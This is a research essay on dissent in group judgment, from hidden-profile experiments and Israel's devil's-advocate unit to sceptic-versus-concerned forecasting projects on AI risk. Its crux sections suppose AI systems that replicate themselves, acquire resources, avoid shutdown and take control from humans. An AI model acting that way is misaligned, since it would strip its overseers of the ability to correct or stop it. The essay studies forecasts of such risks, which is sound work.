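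Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Each candidate had ten attributes. Candidate C was the best, with seven good attributes and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each student received only part of this information, on a sheet that listed three good and three bad attributes for C and four good and two bad for each of the others. Most of C's strengths, and all of the other candidates' weaknesses, were each known to only one student, so a group could find the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile.

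The students chose a favourite individually, and the experimenters used these choices to form the groups. The table shows how often each kind of group chose C.

| Before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
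| Every member had the full information | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. Members of one unanimous group found that they had the same favourite and chose that candidate without exchanging any facts. When the dissenters were wrong, they seem to have helped by prolonging the discussion until more facts about C came up. A lone dissenter was as useful as a three-way split, with about 43% of groups choosing correctly in each case.

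The benefit of wrong dissenters is less certain. If they made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would still occur by chance about 4% of the time, and the experimenters could not assign students to groups entirely at random. Earlier results were less favourable. In Garold Stasser and William Titus's original hidden-profile study in 1985, 12% of divided groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose information all pointed to the same wrong one. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, a single dissenter raised the success rate only from 0% to 5%.

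The evidence that a correct dissenter helps is much stronger, but 38% of the groups with one still chose the wrong candidate. The students also had an advantage over a panel on AI risk, because the experimenters had told them that one candidate was clearly the best and that they could identify this candidate by sharing what they knew. Panels resemble the experiment most when members hold different evidence, for instance when some have seen unpublished results inside an AI company. If all the members have read the same papers, they have less to learn from a longer discussion.

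Real dissent can also do harm. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on disagreement among top managers. Disagreement about strategy was associated with worse relationships, poorer exchange of information and worse results for the organisation. Poor results might cause some of the disagreement, since managers of a failing company have more to argue about. Strategic dissent also includes conflicts over a company's goals, which evidence may not settle. Still, the students in the pilot experiment met once and had no careers at stake, whereas members of a standing panel have to go on working together. Laboratory results therefore probably understate the harm that disagreement does to a panel.

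### Structured techniques in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies use devil's advocacy as one of several structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures intended to reduce bias. Another is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst makes a table with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

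In 2018 Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues criticised these methods in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*. They argued that correcting a bias can produce the opposite bias. A technique that makes analysts less overconfident can make them underconfident, and agencies had no measure that would show when a correction had gone too far. They also argued that dividing a problem into many small judgments, which is supposed to make the result more reliable, can add random error with each judgment. Nobody had tested whether this raised or lowered total random error.

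The first objection applies to a devil's advocate on a panel of forecasters. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and the advocate persuades it to move to 2.5%. This improves the expected Brier score only if the true probability is below 3.75%, the midpoint between the two estimates. Whoever wrote the advocate's instructions chose which way to push, since the panel could just as well have heard the case for 0.1% or for 50%. To avoid prejudging the matter, the panel could appoint one critic to argue for each.

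### The Israeli review unit

Israeli military intelligence has had a formal devil's advocate for decades. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in October 1973, after intelligence officers had held on to what Israelis now call "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel and that Syria would not fight alone. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, the army set up a unit to analyse competing hypotheses on the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

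By 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Israel had deterred Hamas, which ruled Gaza, and that Hamas wanted quiet. The head of the review unit disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 that he challenged the assessment four times in the weeks before the attack of 7 October. He sent papers to senior decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case in a speech at the intelligence branch's annual assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly discussion on 27 September attended by the head of military intelligence.

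He reasoned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. This was a good explanation of why Hamas might act, but the report does not mention a date, a probability or a prediction of a mass invasion.

The account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack had proved him right, but the two papers he describes would be easy to check. Caution is sensible with early accounts of the attack, because Wyss (2024), in *The October 7 Attack*, lists several supposed facts that later turned out to be disputed or false, including the claim that Israeli intelligence had received no warning.

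The unit's weakness may partly explain why the warnings failed, since The Cipher Brief reports that it had shrunk to a handful of staff. But its head could reach the relevant decision-makers, so a lack of access cannot be the whole explanation. The Cipher Brief argues that senior officials treated their view of Hamas as beyond question and refused to see signs of change as early warnings. They had plenty of reminders of the danger, since Israeli media spent the weeks before the attack discussing the 1973 failure and whether it could happen again (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024).

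The officers who received the papers also knew that the unit existed to disagree. How much its disagreement should have changed their estimates depends on how often it gave similar warnings and nothing followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given month is 2% and that the unit issues a warning before 90% of attacks. If it also issues one in half of all quiet months, a warning should raise the estimate only to about 3.5%. If it issues one in just 5% of quiet months, the estimate should rise to about 27%. A unit that objects to everything can still offer good arguments, but the objection alone should not change the estimate.

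Israel also had at least one sincere dissenter. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States quotes an email that "Sergeant V", a non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit, sent to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October 2023, saying that Hamas's attack plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant had conviction and specific evidence but was junior. The head of the review unit had a formal role and an audience, but neither of them changed the assessment.

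The army published its own findings in February 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025). Its investigation found that officers had noticed signs of Hamas activity the night before the attack and explained them away, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. A paper written in September could do little to help officers who had to interpret new signals within hours. When the findings appeared, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry like the one that had led to the review unit.

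### Keeping the role from becoming a ritual

Critics say devil's advocacy becomes a ritual in which the appointed person objects, the group thanks them, and nothing changes. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, attributes this to incentives, since a devil's advocate gains little by pressing the case hard and loses nothing when the consensus wins. It recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge or perspectives, and argues that devil's advocacy works only if the person means what they say. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that even sincerity may not be enough once the group knows the role was assigned.

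Rotating the role of devil's advocate spares any one person a reputation as a contrarian and gives more people practice at criticism. But a newcomer to the role knows less about the subject, and colleagues who dismiss a permanent devil's advocate as someone playing a part may dismiss a temporary one for the same reason. Rotation would not have solved the problem in Israel, where the critic's argument turned out to be right.

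Giving the critic access to data is more promising. In the pilot experiment, groups succeeded when they discussed facts that only one member had. A critic can find flaws in the panel's reasoning by reading its draft. With the raw forecasts, the rejected evidence and the unpublished test results, the critic could also find what the panel left out, and would be less likely to make the same errors as everyone else.

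The Israeli case most strongly supports requiring leaders to answer objections. The head of the review unit had the right to be heard, which is near the bottom of the scale of standing described earlier. A stronger rule would have required the head of military intelligence to reply in writing, say which observations would change the assessment, and check for them. Officials could still have written a dismissive reply, but they would have had to name the evidence behind their confidence, and later readers could have judged that evidence. No experiment described here tested such a requirement, so the argument for it rests on reasoning from one disaster.

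An organisation that cannot find a willing critic could now use a language model. In a 2024 randomised experiment, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI system's recommendation and had a language model argue against either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. Arguing against the recommendation showed some potential to help groups judge when to rely on it, usually without adding much to their perceived workload. A language model has no career to protect and can argue for very different forecasts, such as 0.1% and 50%. But the group knows that it is following an instruction, and Nemeth's participants stopped considering the other side when they knew this about a critic.

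## What happened when sceptics and worried experts had to argue about AI risk together?

Unlike devil's advocates, participants in an adversarial collaboration actually disagree. Dissenters present their views and also help design the study.

Sceptical and concerned forecasters have argued about AI risk in two projects, a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller collaboration in 2023. Neither brought much agreement, but the second produced an unusually detailed account of what the two sides disagree about.

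### How adversarial collaboration works

In many scientific disputes, each side runs its own experiments and the other side criticizes them afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted opponents to agree on the experiment first. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig published a joint test of a disputed error in probability judgment, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. People often think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig had claimed that the error disappears when the question is phrased in terms of frequencies, and Kahneman disagreed. They still interpreted the results of their test differently.

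Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since argued that social scientists should use the method routinely. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Each side first shows that it can describe the other's view without caricature. Then, before anyone sees the data, the two sides agree on what results would move each towards the other. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules.

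These projects can narrow a dispute without producing a winner. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium used brain recordings from 256 people to test two leading theories of consciousness. Some results matched each theory's predictions, but others contradicted important predictions of both. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) reported two studies of whether people's politics predict how well they update their beliefs on evidence. With data from 6,181 people, the opponents at least agreed that broad claims about ideology and rigid thinking were unwarranted.

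According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who take part in such collaborations rarely abandon their original theory, but they often develop a more nuanced one. One participant learned when a collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does.

Agreeing on a test can also make the test less relevant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that opponents looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction may settle for one that tests only a peripheral part of the theories. Forecasters of AI risk face the same difficulty, because a question that both sides can forecast and that will resolve within a few years may have little to do with why they disagree about the risk by 2100.

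### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers with superforecasters, generalists who had a record of very accurate short-term forecasts. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked both in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters and in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

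These were the median estimates for events by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI (AI experts only) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI (AI experts only) | 3% | 0.38% |

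Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement probably had little to do with AI. Sceptics and worried experts often agreed about AI progress over the next few years but disagreed about the risk of extinction.

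The tournament was a weak test of whether debate can change minds. It covered many subjects, and participants commenting on the announcement described a process that made good debate difficult. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant recalled many conversations that had changed people's beliefs, but doubted that any had happened in a comment thread. According to one reader, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

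Critics also questioned whether the superforecasters had heard the best case for concern. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them. One participant on the concerned side admitted being unprepared to explain why AI was more important than people thought.

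### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these criticisms. The project ran in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI, and had 11 participants on each side.

The organisers chose the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned side, the organisers looked for people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

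An "existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is so strict that a disaster that killed 90% of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and other material on the risk. Participants then argued on an online forum and met an opponent for a one-to-one video call every two weeks. On each call they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government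 research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that forecasters would spend ten minutes each on and four that would take about an hour each. All but one would resolve by around 2030.

### How far the estimates moved

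| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell.

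If the 22 participants had been a panel reporting a single estimate, two months of argument would have lowered it from about 14% to 12% using the mean, or from 3.5% to 2.2% using the median. Either result would depend on the organisers' decision to recruit equal numbers from each side. Adding a twelfth sceptic at the sceptics' typical 0.12% would have lowered the final median to 2%, while adding a twelfth concerned participant at 20% instead would have raised it to 2.4%.

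Even the small changes may have had little to do with the debate. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and politicians and the public were beginning to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how policymakers or society were responding. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a public statement by leading figures in AI had made a slowdown seem more likely.

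Some people learned from their opponents. One sceptic raised their estimate from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a dangerous period in which AI systems would be gaining control over humans but not yet be clearly superior. A concerned participant gave more weight to the possibility that AI could take over without killing everyone. Another sceptic, citing the wisdom of crowds, at one point doubled their estimate because most of the others were higher, but still finished below their starting point.

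### How to measure a crux

A good crux needs to be uncertain as well as important. An AI system that killed 100,000 people would alarm almost everyone, but someone who thinks this has almost no chance of happening by 2030 expects to learn little by waiting. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each possible change of mind by its probability.

Call the catastrophe *U* and a "yes" to the crux question *C*. A consistent forecaster's estimates must obey the law of total probability:

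P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*)

Suppose two forecasters are asked whether independent testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if "yes" | 35% | 1.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if "no" | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.2% |

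The concerned forecaster's current estimate is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%, and the sceptic's is 0.1 × 1.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.2%.

The first measure, value of information, is how much better a forecaster expects to predict the catastrophe after learning the answer. It uses the distance between a new estimate *p* and an old estimate *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

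The value of information is the average of this distance for a "yes" and for a "no", weighted by the forecaster's own probability of each answer. With logarithms to base 10, it is about 0.020 for the concerned forecaster and 0.0005 for the sceptic. The sceptic's figure has to be low because a forecaster who is already almost sure that no catastrophe will happen has little left to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore divided each value by the maximum possible for that forecaster, which is the value of being told whether the catastrophe will happen. The question provides about 9% of that maximum for each of our two forecasters.

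The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. The calculation uses a single probability for the crux, found by averaging the two forecasters' log-odds, which gives about 21% here. The gap between their estimates is now 19.8 percentage points. It would grow to 33.9 points after a "yes" and shrink to 9.9 after a "no", so the expected gap is 0.21 × 33.9 + 0.79 × 9.9, or about 15 points. The published measure uses the distance D in both directions instead of percentage points, and on that scale the disagreement should fall by about a third. A negative value means the answer should increase the disagreement.

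However, neither forecaster would accept the figure of 15 points. The sceptic, using their own probability of 10%, expects a gap of 12.3 points, mostly because the concerned forecaster will probably become less worried. The concerned forecaster, using 40%, expects a gap of 19.5 points, which is hardly any change. By the law of total probability, nobody can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, so each side expects any convergence to come from the other.

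During the project, one sceptical participant guessed that there was a 50% chance they would change their forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that the forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold.

### The best cruxes for 2030

The question expected to produce the most convergence was similar to the invented one. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Together, its two versions were the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, while the runner-up was best for seven.

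Yet learning whether the testers found these abilities would settle very little of the disagreement. In the pair with the median result, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.20%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael would raise that forecast to 30.5% if the testers found the abilities and lower it to 19.4% if they did not. Blake would stay within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 0.20% in either case. The pair's combined probability of the finding is about 22%, so the expected gap between them falls by about 1.0 percentage point, from 22.7 to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give a fall of 1.2 points because they applied the 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale to the gap in percentage points.

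The two sides would remain apart whatever the testers found. Most of the expected convergence comes from the chance that the testers find nothing, which would make the concerned side a little less worried. If they did find the abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that narrows the gap by less than one percentage point.

The next table gives the median answers to some of the other questions. Each figure may come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not satisfy the law of total probability.

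| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned estimate if yes / if no | Sceptical estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
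| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' question was whether named alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would become much less worried. If that happened, the concerned participants would become less worried too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference to them. The question therefore did worst of all at bringing the two sides closer together. One sceptic said the researchers seemed to think so differently that a change in their opinion might not be a reason to follow them. Participants probably treated their peers' opinions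 as a sign of what evidence would have appeared by 2030, rather than planning to copy them.

The mathematics question shows that an impressive achievement can be a poor crux. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of several famous problems, including the Millennium Prize problems still unsolved in 2023. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned side did, but neither side's median forecaster expected to learn much about catastrophe from it.

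The only question with a later deadline asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the sceptics. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four expected no change. Some saw explosive growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

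### Agreement about the longer run

The two sides agreed much more about whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

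At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When one of the bad outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
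| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The figures in the last row imply that the concerned group puts the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, which looks like near agreement. Karger, the institute's research director, concludes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about when it will become dangerous.

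Besides timing, the two sides differed in which outcomes they worried about. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' median estimates for the three kinds of extinction add up to less than 0.1%, so almost all of their 7.6% comes from disasters that humanity survives. The concerned side's medians for extinction add up to 15.5%, a little under half of its 35%. The gap remained when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, with medians of 32% for the concerned side and 1% for the sceptics.

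The broader question is still useful to an organisation that has to act on an estimate. A panel that asked only about extinction by 2100 would record the sceptics as almost unconcerned, although many considered their own numbers worryingly high. One sceptic thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying should lead to the same policies, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

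### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues found evidence that the lack of convergence was not due to misunderstanding. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and their summaries of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents had written. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Karger doubts that more time would have helped, since he sees no evidence that people who hardly converged in 50 to 100 hours would agree after 1,000.

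The summaries left out an important argument. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own account of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned side's list was missing the first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. This mirrors the sceptics' leading argument, that humanity will go extinct only if many things go wrong.

Five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, will all happen about 3% of the time. A forecaster who thinks that extinction requires all five steps therefore puts its probability at about 3%, while one who thinks that survival requires them puts extinction at about 97%. A concerned participant called these ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Better data on any single step would not settle which of the two to start from.

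The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually fail, so they wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before becoming much more worried. The concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, and they pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals. People who differ in this way can hear all of each other's arguments and still disagree, because the arguments don't provide new evidence about what AI will do.

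Readers of the institute's account disagreed about what this meant. One thought the failure to persuade skilled forecasters was strong evidence against the case for concern, and suspected that people who have built their lives around AI safety would find it harder to admit a mistake than superforecasters would. This reader's view deserves some weight, but most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. In that case, the concerned group may favour long arguments because of the position they are defending rather than a general habit of mind.

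### What 22 people can and cannot tell us

The project is better evidence of what sceptical and concerned forecasters believe than of the effects of adversarial collaboration. It had no control group of similar people who made the same forecasts in April and May 2023 without meeting their opponents, so the organisers could not tell whether the debate changed anyone's forecast. A second comparison group could have read the best arguments from both sides without discussing them. Groups selected for extreme opinions also tend to give more moderate answers when asked again, so the fall from 25% to 20% might have happened without any debate.

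The organisers selected people who strongly disagreed and left out those in between. A panel that included people who put the risk at 2% or 5% might have converged more, or might have had members who could explain each side to the other. The sceptics also had extra reading and could question specialists who took the risk seriously, while the concerned participants had no equivalent preparation on the case for scepticism. If anything, this should have moved the sceptics more, which makes their small change more striking.

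With 11 people on each side, one unusual participant could easily change the ranking of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by drawing thousands of simulated groups from the real participants. The concerned side's top few questions kept their places. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the other questions in about 75% of the simulated groups, and much of the order below it was noise.

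The conditional forecasts were also shaky, so a statement such as "I would go to 6% if this happened" is not a reliable guide to what the forecaster would do. One question concerned two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 37% if both disasters happened. When they spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, so the disasters went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. Concerned participants also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because politicians were taking an interest.

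Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. According to a reader of the tournament's results, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An institute staff member confirmed that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. The difference between a sceptic at 0.1% and one at 0.0001% may therefore reveal less about their beliefs than it seems to.

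Even the best crux could cause an argument when it resolves. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong found that the crux's criteria could describe tests of very different difficulty. A model that runs on specialised hardware might meet an easy reading of one condition long before it met a strict one. If the two sides had different tests in mind when they made their forecasts, the result could restart the dispute instead of narrowing it.

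Other teams could easily fix some of these problems by randomly assigning participants to debate or to read, recruiting people with moderate views, and asking for each conditional forecast twice. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to organise the arguments in a dispute about visual perception and to suggest experiments in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Similar help might produce better cruxes than the 22 participants found in two months. But even full agreement about 2100 would not show that the estimate had become more accurate.

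### A joint statement without a joint forecast

In a more modest exercise in November 2025, authors from two opposing camps wrote an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. Between them, they had worked on *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did.

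The sceptics and worried experts still disagreed about how soon very powerful AI would arrive. But they agreed that such AI would not be a normal technology if it did arrive soon, that researchers had not solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also supported more transparency from AI companies and more government capacity to follow the technology.

This resembles 2023, when the two sides agreed more about where AI might lead than about how quickly it might get there. The essay listed shared positions without testing either side's forecasts, so it can't show whose are better. Its advantage is that the authors could sign it without settling their dispute. An assessment body could ask its majority and its dissenters for a similar list of precautions both would support, and publish it beside their separate estimates.

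## Which side has forecast AI better so far?

People who expected rapid progress in AI have so far forecast its abilities better than people who expected slow progress. There is much less evidence about who forecasts its harms better.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing superforecasters with domain experts, which is an imperfect substitute for comparing sceptical forecasters with concerned ones. Superforecasters tend to put the risk from AI lower than domain experts do, but each group includes people on both sides.

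### First results from the 2022 tournament

Months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed few minds, but 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

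| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

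These results favour the experts, but less strongly than they appear to, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that would probably get all of them wrong. Suppose someone started out thinking that either group was equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If the correlation between the results were 0.5, they would be worth only about 1.6 independent results, and the odds would be roughly 5 to 1.

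Forecasters had made the same mistake in an earlier contest. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI scores on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated progress, did so again in a follow-up for 2023, and still came closer than experts did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Both accounts can be true if the researchers started further behind and learned faster. Experts also underestimated progress in a mid-2022 survey, where they expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months later, could write one.

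The Olympiad result also bore on a dispute between two people who both take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. A few months before the tournament, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on extinction from AI, expected more sudden jumps and put it at 16% or more. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, with a squared error of about 0.71 compared with Christiano's 0.85, but a forecast of 50% would have beaten both with 0.25. Because Yudkowsky considered the result about twice as likely as Christiano did, someone who had thought their two views equally probable would now favor Yudkowsky's by about 2 to 1, which is a small gain for a theory about the whole course of AI.

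Across all 38 questions, the experts had no advantage over the superforecasters, and the two groups were almost equally accurate in the experts' own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

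Superforecasters did better than experts on some subjects, including climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

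The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better. Although the two fields had different experts, the pattern suggests another explanation, which is that specialists may generally expect their own technology to advance quickly, and AI happened to be the technology that did.

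Neither group's typical member could beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts, which cancels out some individual errors, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the median still did not beat the extended trend. This improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so for short-run questions, combining forecasts mattered far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster.

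### Can a track record identify the right dissenter?

The tournament results suggest that comparing past forecasting accuracy won't help an organisation much in choosing between a dissenter who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 20%. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Suppose an assessment body ranks 100 candidates by their short-run scores and appoints the top 25. If accuracy is unrelated to views on risk, the 25 should hold about the same range of views as the 100. The body could defend its selection to both sides, since choosing accurate people would favour neither, but it would be no closer to knowing whether 0.1% or 20% was right. If it weighted the members' estimates by their scores, its main estimate of the risk by 2100 would on average stay the same, but would be less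 stable because it depended on fewer people.

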